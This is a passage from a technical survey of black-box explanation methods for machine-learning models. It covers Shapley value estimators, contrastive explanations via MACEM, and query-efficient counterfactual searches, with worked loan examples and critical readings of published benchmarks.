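| Estimator | Film review (14) | Image patches (16) | Estate (15) | CG60, synthetic (60) | NHANES, health (79) |
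|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 62 | 12 | 530 | 14 | 350 |
| LeverageSHAP | 7.7 | 3.5 | 34 | 2.5 | 62 |
| PolySHAP, third order | 8.0 | 3.8 | 0.032 | – | – |
| Regression adjustment with trees | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 7.6 | 24 |
| OddSHAP | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.051 | 0.62 | 5.8 |

OddSHAP had the lowest error on all four datasets with 60 or more features, including two not shown here. Regression adjustment was slightly better on the film reviews and image patches, but worse than LeverageSHAP on the synthetic data. *PolySHAP* notes that tree surrogates have a built-in advantage on the tabular tasks in its benchmark, because the models to explain are also made of trees.

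For the neural networks in the table, the choice of estimator matters less than these ratios suggest. On the image patches, the typical error is the square root of the table's value, about 0.006 for LeverageSHAP and 0.004 for OddSHAP, a difference few readers of a saliency map would notice. The gains matter more for inputs with many features, or when each query is slow or expensive. None of these estimators changes what a Shapley value means or makes up for a badly chosen baseline or for masked inputs unlike anything in the training data.

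### Searching for a single important window

Random masks spend many queries on unimportant parts of an image. Mokuwe, Burke and Bosman (2020), in *Black-Box Saliency Map Generation Using Bayesian Optimisation*, instead use the scores collected so far to decide where to put the next occlusion window. The search covers the window's horizontal position, its vertical position and its size, with eight sizes from 50 to 150 pixels:

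1. Cover a random window with grey and record the drop in the class score.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to all the drops recorded so far. This statistical model predicts the drop for every untried window and the uncertainty of each prediction.
3. Choose the window with the greatest expected improvement over the best drop so far. This favours windows with a high predicted drop and windows about which the model is very uncertain.
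4. Query the model with that window covered, and return to step 2.

After 200 queries, the predicted drops form the saliency map. Trying all eight sizes at every position of a 224 × 224 image would take 401,408 queries. At ten milliseconds per query, that would take more than an hour, compared with two seconds for 200 queries. Refitting the Gaussian process adds computing time that grows with the cube of the number of queries, so the method suits a small number of queries.

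Mokuwe and colleagues tested it on 500 ImageNet photographs with the network VGG16. They measured how much of each map's total saliency fell inside a box around the object. The method scored about as well as several gradient-based methods. It also scored better than exhaustive occlusion, which is odd because the Gaussian process only approximates the exhaustive map. This is probably because the measure gives higher scores to maps with one compact region over the object, whether or not the network used the rest of the picture, and the search tends to produce such maps.

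Like occlusion, the search can also miss redundant evidence. In the A-or-B example, a window that covers only one part does not lower the score. If A and B lie in opposite corners of the image, even the largest window cannot cover both, so the optimiser finds neither, however many queries it uses. To find them, it would have to search over masks with several separate regions.

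## Contrastive explanations by descent on estimated gradients

A contrastive explanation consists of a pertinent positive, which is a minimal part of the input that keeps the prediction, and a pertinent negative, which is a minimal addition that changes it. Shapley values don't always show which parts of an input are enough for a prediction, since they are the same for "A or B" as for "A and B". A contrastive explanation distinguishes these two models.

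*Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the contrastive explanations method (CEM), which searches for both using the exact gradients of a neural network. A year later, Dhurandhar and colleagues built a black-box version that uses estimated gradients, the model agnostic contrastive explanations method (MACEM).

### What is present and what is missing

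The terms "pertinent positive" and "pertinent negative" come from medicine and criminology. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia, and a doctor who finds no chills or sputum will probably diagnose flu. The three symptoms are the pertinent positive. Chills and sputum are the pertinent negative, because their presence would have changed the diagnosis.

A pertinent negative is absent from the input, unlike a feature with a negative attribution, which is present and counts against the prediction. In one CEM example, a network recognised a handwritten 3, and the pertinent negative was a short horizontal line at the top that would have turned it into a 5. An attribution with a black baseline assigns zero to the black pixels where that line would be. The benchmark *XAI-Units* (2025) includes a synthetic model in which a feature changes the output by being zero, but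 its reference attributions come from replacing features with zero, so the missing feature still gets an attribution of zero.

With more than two classes, the search picks the class that takes the least change to reach. When CEM was applied to a network that sorted a company's invoices into low, medium and high risk, the pertinent negative for one medium-risk invoice was the vendor's appearance on a list of forbidden parties, which would have raised the risk to high. The explanation therefore did not show what would have lowered it. Dhurandhar and colleagues say that pertinent negatives help most when the classes are similar, because a list of everything that distinguishes a microwave from an aeroplane, for example, would overwhelm the reader.

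### The two objectives

MACEM looks for a change δ to the input x. Let t be the predicted class, f_i the score of class i (for example, its log-probability) and b the vector of base values, which is MACEM's name for the baseline. The pertinent negative solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; c\,\max\Big\{f_t(x+\delta)-\max_{i\ne t}f_i(x+\delta),\,-\kappa\Big\}+\beta\|\delta\|_1+\|\delta\|_2^2-\gamma\,p(x+\delta)$$

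$$\text{subject to}\quad |x+\delta-b|\;\ge\;|x-b|\quad\text{for every feature}$$

The first term is a hinge loss. It is positive while the original class has the highest score, and it falls until another class leads by the margin κ. Beyond that point it is flat, so pushing the scores further apart does not reduce it. The constant c sets how much changing the class matters relative to keeping the change to the input small.

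The next two terms form the elastic-net penalty. The sum of absolute changes, weighted by β, pushes small changes to exactly zero, so the explanation includes few features. The sum of squares discourages large changes to any one feature.

The optional last term rewards realistic inputs, using p, an estimate of how likely an input is in the data. For this, CEM used an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, poorly if they are unusual. On handwritten digits, it produced thicker, more legible strokes. For text, Chemmengath, Azad and colleagues (2022) used a language model to keep the changed sentences fluent. The MACEM experiments set γ to zero, so the objective did not rule out unlikely combinations of values.

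The constraint makes the change an addition. Every feature must stay at least as far from its base value as it was in the original input. For the pertinent positive, the inequality is reversed, the hinge rewards keeping the class, and the penalty applies to the distance from the base values:

$$\min_{\delta}\; c\,\max\Big\{\max_{i\ne t}f_i(x+\delta)-f_t(x+\delta),\,-\kappa\Big\}+\beta\|x+\delta-b\|_1+\|x+\delta-b\|_2^2-\gamma\,p(x+\delta)$$

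$$\text{subject to}\quad |x+\delta-b|\;\le\;|x-b|\quad\text{for every feature}$$

### One search, step by step

Both methods solve these problems with FISTA, a form of gradient descent for objectives with an absolute-value penalty. For a pertinent negative, MACEM proceeds as follows:

1. Start with no change, δ = 0.
2. Query the model at the current point and at nearby points in random directions, and estimate the gradient with the two-point estimator. Only the hinge term requires queries, since the gradient of the squared penalty is known.
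3. Take a step against the gradient.
4. Shrink every entry of δ towards zero by β, and set entries smaller than β to zero.
5. Project the result onto the allowed set, by moving each feature that breaks the constraint to the nearest permitted value.
6. Continue a little further in the direction of the last move, which speeds up the descent, and return to step 2.

After the last step, MACEM returns the change with the smallest penalty among those that changed the class.

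Suppose a bank refuses an applicant whose debt is £2,000 above the median and whose savings are at the median. Let D and S be debt and savings relative to their medians, in thousands of pounds, and let the model's log-odds of approval be 0.5 + S − D. The applicant's log-odds are −1.5. An applicant with median debt and savings has log-odds of 0.5 and gets the loan.

This example uses c = 10, β = 0.1, κ = 0 and a step size of 0.05, and omits the extra move in step 6. With exact gradients, the first step lowers debt by 0.5 and raises savings by 0.5, and shrinking reduces both changes to 0.4. The constraint doesn't allow debt to move closer to its median, so the projection restores it to £2,000 above the median but keeps the rise in savings. By the fifth step, that rise has reached £1,640 and the model approves the loan. The penalty then reduces the rise, and with smaller steps the search settles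 near £1,500. The pertinent negative is therefore just over £1,500 of extra savings.

For the pertinent positive, savings are already at their base value and must stay there, while debt can fall to just over £500 above the median before the bank would approve the loan. The full explanation is that the bank would have refused it even with much less debt, but would have granted it with £1,500 more in savings.

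The result depends on c. With c = 1, the objective is lowest at £450 of extra savings, which doesn't change the decision. CEM therefore tried nine values of c in turn, multiplying it by ten whenever a search failed, and ran 1,000 steps for each. With gradients estimated from 50 directions, those 9,000 steps would take 459,000 queries.

The size of the shrinkage is another hidden setting. In standard FISTA, step 4 subtracts β times the step size, but the loop printed in both papers subtracts β itself. This has the same effect as dividing β by the step size in the objective, which raises the sparsity penalty in the example from 0.1 to 2. The search therefore favours few changes more strongly than the printed β suggests.

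### Base values

CEM treated zero as the absence of a feature, which suits a digit on a black background but not an applicant's age. MACEM lets the user choose the base values, with medians and most common values as the defaults. Dhurandhar and colleagues argue that a common value is the least informative. Most health records show no cancer, for instance, so one that shows cancer should stand out. Outliers also have little effect on the median, and it is zero for features that are zero in most records.

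These defaults can make the pertinent positive empty. If the model already assigns the base point to the predicted class, the sparsest input with that class keeps nothing from the original. The problem is common because a two-class model must assign the base point to one of its classes, so with κ = 0 every prediction of that class (every approval, in the example above) has an empty pertinent positive. For such cases, Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations*, suggest giving only the pertinent negative or requiring some features to keep their original values.

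### Categorical features

A gradient needs features that can change gradually, but an applicant either rents or owns a home. MACEM offers two ways around this.

The frequency map places the categories on a line from 0 to 1 according to how often they occur. With c_max as the count of the most common category, a category with count n gets the position

$$r=\frac{c_{\max}-n}{c_{\max}-1}$$

If 11 applicants own their home, 6 rent and 1 lives rent-free, these categories are placed on a line at 0, 0.5 and 1. The search moves along this line, and MACEM rounds to the nearest category before each query. Rounding turns the model into a step function, so a move of less than 0.25 from "rent" does not change the score.

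This method assumes that rarity is a sensible measure of distance. Two categories with the same count get the same position, however different they are. The constraint also stops a pertinent negative from moving to a more common category. For example, a tenant could learn that living rent-free, which is rarer than renting, would have changed the decision, but not that owning a home, which is more common, would have done so.

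Simplex sampling doesn't require the categories of a feature to be ordered. It represents a categorical feature by a list of probabilities, one per category, and defines the score as the model's average score over categories drawn with those probabilities. An applicant who is "70% renting, 30% owning" scores 0.7 times the renter's score plus 0.3 times the owner's. This average changes smoothly with the probabilities even if the model is a tree, for the same reason that random masking gives a smooth function of the keep-probabilities.

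Simplex sampling needs more queries. With several categorical features, MACEM has to estimate the average by sampling, so ten samples per value would turn 5,000 queries into 50,000. It also draws each feature independently, which can produce an unemployed applicant with ten years in their current job. A search may also end at a mixture that describes no real applicant, so the user has to round it to actual categories and check the class again. Dhurandhar and colleagues consider simplex sampling better founded in theory but used the frequency map in their experiments because it needs fewer queries.

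### Tests on trees and forests

The MACEM experiments covered five datasets, with decision trees of depth five or less and forests of 100 trees. Each search took 100 steps with 50 random directions per step, or about 5,000 queries, and a full explanation needs two searches. In one example from the German Credit data, a tree rejected an application. According to the pertinent positive, the tree would still have rejected it if the applicant had not needed a co-applicant and had owed less on credit cards. According to the pertinent negative, it would have accepted the application if the applicant had had more money in the current account, a lower instalment rate and no dependants, though an applicant could hardly act on the last of these.

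Every explanation that MACEM returned was valid, meaning that the positives kept the class and the negatives changed it. The table shows how often this was true of explanations derived from LIME.

| Dataset | Features | LIME positives valid (tree, forest) | LIME negatives valid (tree, forest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 20 | 96%, 90% | 10%, 9% |
| FICO, home loans | 24 | 91%, 46% | 49%, 41% |
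| Sky survey | 17 | 58%, 47% | 25%, 40% |
| Vertebral column | 6 | 33%, 91% | 45%, 19% |
| Smell of molecules | 4,869 | 79%, 74% | 13%, 19% |

The comparison is weak evidence about LIME, which was not designed to produce pertinent negatives. Dhurandhar and colleagues constructed LIME's pertinent negatives by setting the features that supported the prediction to their base values and keeping the rest. This removes evidence, whereas a pertinent negative should add it. They also did not check the results against the model. MACEM discards every candidate that fails this check, so its 100% follows from its design. A comparison with another search method given the same number of queries would have been fairer.

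It would be more informative to know how often MACEM finds nothing. *Learning to Initialize Gradient Descent Using Gradient Descent* (2020) reports that a search for pertinent negatives found none in the FICO data. Its models and constraints may have differed from MACEM's, but the result shows that a search on this dataset can fail. In the same paper, learning where to start the search produced sparser pertinent negatives on handwritten digits.

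Two further tests compared the features that each method ranked highest. In the first, MACEM's ranking correlated better than LIME's with the effect of resetting features in 19 of 20 comparisons, though the difference was sometimes only 0.02. The second measured overlap with the features of an ideal explanation, and used a suitable training example as that ideal. If MACEM's explanation was closer to the base values than the example was, the test used MACEM's explanation as the ideal instead. MACEM's lead in the second test is therefore weak evidence, because the test partly scores MACEM against itself.

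The tree paths are better evidence because they show which features the model used. For more than 80% of inputs in the German Credit and smell data, the pertinent positives matched features near the top of the tree, while the pertinent negatives matched features near the bottom. This is plausible because the smallest change that reaches another class will often affect only the last test or two.

One expert in finance and one in neuroscience also rated 50 explanations from each method without knowing which method had produced them. The table shows how many they considered reasonable.

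| Expert and model | Positives, MACEM | Positives, LIME | Negatives, MACEM | Negatives, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, tree | 41 | 34 | 39 | 15 |
| Finance, forest | 44 | 27 | 38 | 19 |
| Neuroscience, tree | 43 | 34 | 40 | 18 |
| Neuroscience, forest | 41 | 32 | 39 | 20 |

The gap between 41 and 34 is about 1.6 standard errors if the two sets are independent samples, so it could be due to chance, although the other three rows differ in the same direction. The gap for negatives is much too large to be due to chance, but it again depends on the constructed LIME negatives. The experts judged whether an explanation made sense to them, not whether it matched the model.

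### Dividing the query budget between steps

Using fifty directions per step makes each step more accurate than using fewer, but leaves fewer steps for the same number of queries. *The Multi-Query Paradox in Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Lin, Song and Xu, 2025) proves that if the method averages the directions, one direction per step is always best for smooth functions without constraints. With the best step size, a step that averages q directions guarantees a fraction q/(q + d + 1) of the progress of an exact gradient step, so doubling q less than doubles the guaranteed progress.

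Their budget counts directions, however, and each step also needs the score at its starting point. With q + 1 queries per step, the guaranteed progress per query is

$$\frac{q}{(q+1)(q+d+1)}$$

which is highest near q = √(d + 1). That is about 5 directions for the 20 features of German Credit and about 70 for the 4,869 features of the smell data. The table converts MACEM's budget of 5,100 queries, including the starting points, into the equivalent number of exact gradient steps.

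| Method | 20 features | 4,869 features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 direction per step | 116 | 0.5 |
| 5 directions per step | 163 | 0.9 |
| 50 directions per step | 70 | 1.0 |
| Coordinate differences | 242 | 1 |

By this measure, 50 directions suited the smell data but wasted queries on the other four datasets, which all have fewer than 50 features. Coordinate differences would have been more than three times as efficient on German Credit. This is consistent with Lin and colleagues' analysis of the other estimator, which projects the gradient onto the queried directions instead of averaging. In the strongly convex case, that estimator works best with all d directions.

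The table is only a guide, because MACEM's objective has constraints and a hinge, and a tree has no useful gradient. Trees are another reason to change one feature at a time. A random direction of length 1 in 20 dimensions moves each feature by only about 0.22, so with the same smoothing radius, a coordinate change can reach a threshold about 4.5 times as far away. If no query crosses a threshold, the estimated gradient is zero and the search stays at its starting point.

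### Mirror descent for images

An image has too many pixels for coordinate differences at every step. *Adaptive Zeroth-Order Optimisation of Nonconvex Composite Objectives* addresses this with mirror descent, which changes how far each feature moves in response to the same gradient. The method tracks a transformed value for each feature,

$$\theta_i=\operatorname{sign}(x_i)\,\ln\big(d\,|x_i|+1\big)$$

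and applies the gradient step to θ_i instead of x_i. For a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, d = 3,072. If a feature starts at zero, a total step of 1 in θ moves it by only 0.0006, while a total step of 8 moves it by 0.97. Random errors in the gradient tend to cancel over many steps and leave a pixel near zero, while a consistent slope produces a large change. This suits explanations that should involve few pixels.

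The directions are vectors of +1s and −1s. The paper bounds the number of queries needed to reach a point where the gradient, adjusted for the penalty and constraints, is no larger than ε. The bound grows as ln d/ε⁴, where d is the number of input values, compared with d/ε⁴ for ordinary projected descent. Going from a handwritten digit with 784 pixels to a colour image with 3,072 values increases d almost fourfold but ln d by only a fifth.

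The bound for the adaptive version, which sets its own step size, still has a term that grows with the square of the largest total change the search may make. For a digit, that total could be nearly 784. Shao, Sivrikaya and Albayrak (2022), in *Adaptive Stochastic Optimisation of Nonconvex Composite Objectives*, removed this dependence by averaging each new point with the previous one. They also reused earlier gradient estimates to lower the bound to about (ln d)²/ε³, but this gave no significant advantage on contrastive explanations. Ignoring constants, the newer bound is lower only if ε is below 1/ln d, or about 0.12 for these colour images.

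The original experiments tested the methods on 200 digits from MNIST and 200 small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, with 200 directions per step. On the digits, mirror descent was clearly ahead for the first 50 steps and reached the lowest objective for pertinent negatives. For pertinent positives, ordinary descent slightly beat mirror descent with a fixed step size but lost to the adaptive version. Mirror descent had a larger advantage on the photographs, where the adaptive version was as fast as the best fixed step size found by trial. Adapting the step size saves queries because each fixed step size tried needs its own search. The penalties also need tuning, and a companion paper, *Optimistic Optimisation of Composite Objective with Exponentiated Update* (2022), chose them by running FISTA on ten images.

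These experiments measured the value of the objective, not the quality of the explanations, and the difference matters for the photographs. *Learning to Initialize Gradient Descent Using Gradient Descent* holds that pertinent negatives do not apply to colour images, because they have no background colour to represent absence. The mirror-descent experiments avoided this problem by allowing any change that left a valid image, whether it brightened or darkened a pixel. But without the restriction to additions, the definition does not distinguish a pertinent negative from an adversarial example.

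More recent optimisers relax other assumptions. *Zeroth-Order Methods for Stochastic Nonconvex Nonsmooth Composite Optimization* (2025) covers functions with kinks, such as a hinge loss or a network of rectified linear units, combined with an elastic-net penalty. *Query-Efficient Zeroth-Order Algorithms for Nonconvex Constrained Optimization* (Jin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) allows black-box constraints and estimates only a random block of the gradient at each step. *A Unified Zeroth-Order Proximal Newton-Type Framework for Composite Optimization* (2026) adds curvature estimates, and its method needed fewer queries than simpler methods on most of the paper's classification problems. All three methods fit the form of the contrastive objective, but the papers do not test them on explanations.

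### Are pertinent negatives just counterfactuals?

Artelt and Hammer argue that finding a pertinent negative is the same problem as finding a counterfactual. They write it as

$$\min_{\delta}\|\delta\|_1\quad\text{subject to the model giving } x+\delta \text{ a different class}$$

and substitute x′ = x + δ, which gives the usual definition of the nearest counterfactual. Any method for counterfactuals can then find pertinent negatives. They also object that CEM and MACEM depend on several settings and do not guarantee that the explanation is unique or optimal. For linear classifiers, their own formulation is a linear program, which a standard solver can solve exactly, but it requires knowledge of the model.

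Their formula leaves out the constraint relative to the base values, which changes the answer in the loan example. The applicant could get the loan by saving £1,500 more, paying off £1,500 of debt, or combining the two. These counterfactuals are equally close by the sum of absolute changes. MACEM can return only the first, because the others move debt towards the median. The only debt reduction it permits is to at least £2,000 below the median, which means paying off at least £4,000. A pertinent negative in MACEM's sense is a counterfactual restricted to additions, and this restriction can hide the change most useful to the applicant. Someone refused because of high debt would not learn that somewhat less debt would have been enough.

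The pertinent positive has no such equivalent, and it has more than one definition. MACEM reduces the applicant's debt to just over £500 above the median, the smallest excess that still leads to refusal. Artelt and Hammer first find which features must differ from their base values, then move those features back as close as possible to their original values. Their method would keep the full £2,000, which shows that the applicant's actual debt is enough for refusal but not, as MACEM's answer does, how much of it was enough.

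Recent work on formal explanations defines "enough" more strictly. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take. The applicant's debt is not sufficient in this sense, because it guarantees the prediction only while savings stay at the median, and high enough savings would outweigh it. A set is contrastive if changing its features can flip the prediction, which is possible exactly when the remaining features are not sufficient. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) builds on this link. For neural additive models, which add up the outputs of small networks that each take a few features as input, it extends its algorithm to find provably smallest contrastive sets when few features interact. Izza and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand*, use tests for adversarial examples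 to make such computations practical for models with many features. *Why this and not that?* (2025) defines contrastive explanations in logic, as answers to "Why P, but not Q?"

Such proofs need a description of the model. With queries alone, no finite number of failed attempts can rule out a smaller change unless the user assumes something about how the model behaves between the queried points. MACEM's negatives are valid because it checks them, but they may not be minimal. Queries can still locate the decision boundary more precisely. *ACE* (Guerrero and Rojas, 2025) uses a statistical model of the boundary to choose the most informative points to query next, and reports needing fewer queries than existing counterfactual methods.

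## Counterfactual search without gradient estimates

An ordinary counterfactual, unlike a pertinent negative, may change features in either direction. Several methods find counterfactuals without estimating a gradient, by querying the model on many altered inputs and choosing among them. Some need only the predicted label.

### What the search minimises

Wachter and colleagues treat the search for a counterfactual as an optimisation problem, which Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, write in the form

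$$\min_{\delta}\;\ell\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)+\lambda\,\operatorname{dist}(x,\,x+\delta)$$

Here x + δ is the altered input, y is the desired prediction and ℓ is a penalty for any other prediction. The weight λ sets how much a large change counts against a candidate.

Suppose an applicant scores 0.40, every extra £1,000 of income adds 0.01, and the bank lends only above 0.50. The nearest counterfactual is a raise of just over £10,000. If ℓ is the squared difference from 0.50 and r is the raise in thousands, the objective is (0.01r − 0.1)² + λr, which is lowest at r = 10 − 5,000λ. With λ = 0.0002, the search returns a raise of £9,000, which leaves the score at 0.49 and the loan refused. Any positive λ makes the raise too small, so the user has to set the target above 0.50 and check the result.

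If ℓ is instead 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval, any λ below 0.1 gives the right answer. But this penalty is constant on each side of the boundary, so its gradient is zero there and can't guide gradient descent.

A counterfactual is valid if it receives the desired prediction. Ideally it is also sparse (it changes few features), plausible (it resembles real data) and actionable (the person could make the change). *Multi-Objective Counterfactual Explanations* (Dandl, Molnar and colleagues, 2020) measures four criteria separately. The table uses the names for the criteria from *counterfactuals* (2023), which describes an R package that includes this method.

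| Criterion | Measure, lower is better |
|---|---|
| Validity | Distance from the score to the desired range |
| Proximity | Average change per feature, as a share of that feature's range (a changed category counts as 1) |
| Sparsity | Number of changed features |
| Plausibility | Distance to the nearest real record, measured like proximity |

Actionability enters as a constraint. The user lists features that must stay fixed, such as country of birth, and sets limits for the others.

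### Locating the boundary from labels

With label-only access, as with decision trees, the estimated gradient is zero unless a query crosses the decision boundary. If an applicant is five smoothing radii from a flat boundary, a Gaussian perturbation crosses it in about three of every ten million queries. At three radii, it crosses in about one of every 740.

Bisection needs only the model's labels and one input on each side of the boundary. Suppose the bank refuses the applicant at an income of £30,000 and approves at £60,000. The explainer queries the midpoint, £45,000. If the bank approves, the boundary lies between £30,000 and £45,000, and the next query is £37,500. Each query halves the interval, so ten queries narrow it from £30,000 to about £29.

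Bisection finds a boundary point on one line, but a closer one may lie in another direction. If the line makes an angle of 60 degrees with the shortest route to a flat boundary, the crossing is twice as far away as the nearest boundary point. The line may also cross the boundary several times, and bisection finds only one of the crossings, not necessarily the nearest.

### Growing spheres around the input

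Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning*, search in all directions at once. Their method, Growing Spheres, needs no training data and no known input from the other class. The user supplies the input x, with all features on the same scale, a starting radius η and a number of points n per round. The search works as follows:

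1. Draw n random points within distance η of x and query their labels.
2. If any point has a different label from x, halve η and start again, in case the boundary is closer still.
3. Otherwise, draw n points in the next shell outwards, of thickness η, and keep moving outwards until a point has a different label.
4. Keep the closest such point.
5. Take the feature that changed least, reset it to its original value and query again. Repeat until a reset brings back the original label, then return the last point before that reset.

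The loop as printed in the paper skips the shell between η and 2η. If the search has just halved the radius, it has already found a different label in that shell. The result can then be nearly twice as far away as a point it has already queried.

In one test, a random forest used 58 features to predict whether a news article would get more than 1,400 shares. For one article predicted to be unpopular, adding 2,016 shares to the least popular article it referenced and 913 to the most popular articles with the same keywords was enough to change the prediction. For 80% of the 11,893 test articles, the counterfactual changed nine features or fewer.

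Random directions become inefficient as the number of features grows. With 20 features, about one random point in 10,000 lies beyond a flat boundary when the sphere's radius is 1.4 times the distance to that boundary. With 784 features, the same share requires a radius of about 7.5 times that distance. Step 5 then shortens the change by resetting features, but it does so in a fixed order and stops at the first failure, even if resetting a different feature would have worked.

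The method also cannot check whether a point is realistic. Laugel and colleagues applied it to a classifier that distinguished handwritten 8s from 9s. No counterfactual changed more than 62 of the 784 pixels, but one altered 9 that the classifier labelled as an 8 still looked like a noisy 9. They consider this a weakness of the classifier that the explanation correctly exposed.

Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, also attribute implausible counterfactuals to the model. They generate counterfactuals during training and penalise the model when these differ from real examples of the target class. This reduced the implausibility of later counterfactuals by up to 90%. The method requires gradients and control over training, so the model's developer can use it, but someone who can only query the model cannot.

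### Evolutionary search with several objectives

The multi-objective counterfactuals method (MOC) of Dandl and colleagues avoids choosing weights in advance. It needs score access, a set of real records and a desired range for the score, and it searches with a genetic algorithm:

1. Create a population of altered copies of the input. A feature that strongly affects the score when it varies alone is more likely to start with a new value.
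2. Query every copy and compute the four measures in the table above.
3. Create new copies by mixing the features of existing ones, adding noise to numbers and switching categories at random. Now and then, reset a feature to its original value.
4. Rank all copies. One copy dominates another if it is at least as good on all four measures and better on at least one. Undominated copies come first, and ties go to copies that differ most from the rest in their measures and feature values.
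5. Keep the best and return to step 2. Stop after a set number of generations or when the set no longer improves.

MOC returns a set of candidates with different trade-offs. In a test on the German Credit data, a support vector machine gave a 22-year-old woman a probability of 0.41 of being a good credit risk. She had asked for 5,951 marks over 48 months. MOC returned 136 candidates, of which 82 reached the target of at least 0.5. All 82 shortened the loan, and 86% also changed the amount. This suggests that the duration was the main obstacle for this model, although the model was only 64% accurate.

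The other 54 candidates did not change the decision. The ranking allows this because the unchanged input has a distance of zero, so nothing can dominate it. MOC can rank candidates outside the desired range lower, but the user still has to check validity and choose among the rest. With label-only access, the validity measure has only two values and no longer improves as a candidate gets closer to the decision boundary. The search then depends on mutations that happen to cross the boundary.

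### Bayesian optimisation with ACE

Guerrero and Rojas designed ACE (adaptive sampling for counterfactual explanations) for models whose owner limits or charges for queries. It needs only labels, plus some reference records for judging plausibility. Like the search for an occlusion window described earlier, it uses a Gaussian process to choose each query. Here the Gaussian process is a classifier, which turns the observed labels into a smooth estimate f̂ of the probability of one class. The search has six steps:

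1. Query about 30 starting points, either random or from known records.
2. Fit the Gaussian-process classifier to their labels.
3. Define the cost of any candidate z as

$$J(z)=\operatorname{dist}(x,z)+\lambda\,\big|\hat f(z)-0.5\big|+\beta\,\|z-x\|_1$$

   and make it infinite if z is an outlier among the reference records. The boundary is where f̂ = 0.5.
4. Query the candidate with the largest expected improvement, E[max(0, J_best − J(z))], where J_best is the lowest cost so far. Refit the classifier, increase λ and repeat until the candidates settle.
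5. Evaluate the fitted classifier at 8,000 evenly spread points, which takes no queries. Among those with f̂ closest to 0.5, pick the one nearest to x.
6. Check its label. Stop if it is valid but farther away than the previous answer. Otherwise, return to step 4.

In this formula λ multiplies the prediction term, not the distance, so increasing it pushes the search towards the boundary. The paper's text describes multiplying λ by 1.5 each time, but the printed algorithm raises it to the power 1.5. Starting from 10, λ would reach its maximum of 10¹⁵ after about 80 queries if multiplied and after only seven if raised to the power, and only the latter fits the reported totals.

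ACE can't start if all the initial points have the same label. If the bank approves 5% of random profiles, a sample of 30 will contain no approvals about one time in five. The fitted boundary can also be wrong between queried points, so the search may miss a small region of approvals. Checking the label of the final counterfactual shows whether it is valid, but not whether the search missed a closer one.

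### Queries saved and distance lost

Guerrero and Rojas compared ACE with MOC, Growing Spheres and BayCon, another method that fits a surrogate, using a random forest as the black box. For 100 inputs, the table shows the average number of queries and, after the semicolon, the average distance, with each feature divided by its standard deviation.

| Dataset (features) | ACE | BayCon | MOC | Growing Spheres |
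|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood (4) | 63; 1.83 | 1,091; 0.82 | 504; 1.80 | 30,633; 0.65 |
| Diabetes (8) | 72; 2.46 | 1,239; 2.04 | 1,753; 2.09 | 27,463; 3.20 |
| Breast cancer (9) | 67; 2.45 | 2,045; 2.42 | 890; 3.36 | 36,803; 2.62 |
| Software faults (21) | 57; 4.05 | 3,730; 2.57 | 1,104; 11.87 | 79,763; 9.59 |

ACE used by far the fewest queries, but BayCon found closer counterfactuals on all four datasets. On the blood data, ACE's were more than twice as far away as BayCon's. Part of the gap may exist because ACE excludes outliers, and the nearest counterfactual is sometimes an unusual record. ACE also scored much better on plausibility, but the plausibility score uses the same outlier measure that ACE applies during its search. The paper's overall ranking weights the number of queries at 35%, more than any other criterion.

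MOC's low validity in these tests, 13% and 19% for two inputs from the software data, also needs cautious interpretation. MOC by design returns a set that includes invalid candidates, and the comparison kept only the candidate with the lowest ACE cost, which is low for candidates near the boundary on either side.

Growing Spheres performed worse with categorical features. On a noughts-and-crosses dataset with nine categorical features, it used about 890,000 queries for one input and succeeded in 11% of runs. For another input, it failed after a million queries in every run. ACE found counterfactuals for both inputs with fewer than 70 queries, by changing one square.

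The largest input was a single image of 784 pixels. ACE turned an 8 into a 9 with 59 queries, 50 of them for the starting points. It chose these points from a compressed version of the image data, which made the problem easier. One image isn't enough to tell how often this works, and the systematic tests used at most 21 features.

### Comparison with a gradient-based search

*GradCFA* (Sanderson, Mao and Woo, 2025) presents a white-box method that computes exact gradients of a loss combining validity, distance, sparsity, plausibility and diversity. When the search gets stuck, the method adds noise to the changed features and continues. The paper compares it with two other gradient-based methods, Wachter's original method and DiCE, and with CARE, a genetic algorithm, on credit approvals using a neural network with 14 input features.

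| Method | Distance | Features changed | Distance from real data | Probability of desired class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCFA | 0.15 | 18% | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Wachter | 0.03 | 10% | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| DiCE | 0.12 | 28% | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| CARE | 0.18 | 56% | 0.47 | 0.66 |

GradCFA beat the genetic method on every measure here. However, Sanderson and colleagues tuned its settings on the test set, and its loss includes the quantities that the table reports. Its counterfactuals were also not always sensible. One lowered a 34-year-old applicant's age to 28, although the user can forbid such changes.

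These numbers can't be compared with ACE's. The datasets differ, the distances use different scales, and GradCFA measures validity by the average probability of the desired class, while ACE counts how often the label changes. The papers also measure computation differently. Sanderson and colleagues report that running time grows as n³ + μn, for n counterfactuals and μ steps, but they don't report the number of model evaluations.

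The number of queries can still be estimated roughly from the published loss curves, which cover several thousand steps. Without exact gradients, each step would need at least 15 queries for 14 features, so one counterfactual would take tens of thousands of queries. ACE used about 70 on datasets of broadly similar size.

### Explaining the outcomes of a group

A bank or regulator may want to know what would have changed the outcomes of a whole group of applicants. Computing a separate counterfactual for each applicant doesn't answer this well, because many small individual changes can add up to an unrealistic population. *DISCOVER* (Gu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) searches for an altered group that stays close to the original while its scores approach a target distribution.

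They measure the distance between two sets of scores by sorting both, pairing them in order and averaging the squared differences. If three applicants score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and the target is 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, every pair differs by 0.3 and the distance is 0.09. For inputs with several features, they project the data onto many random lines and average the distances along them. The objective is

$$Q=(1-w)\,Q_{\text{inputs}}+w\,Q_{\text{outputs}}$$

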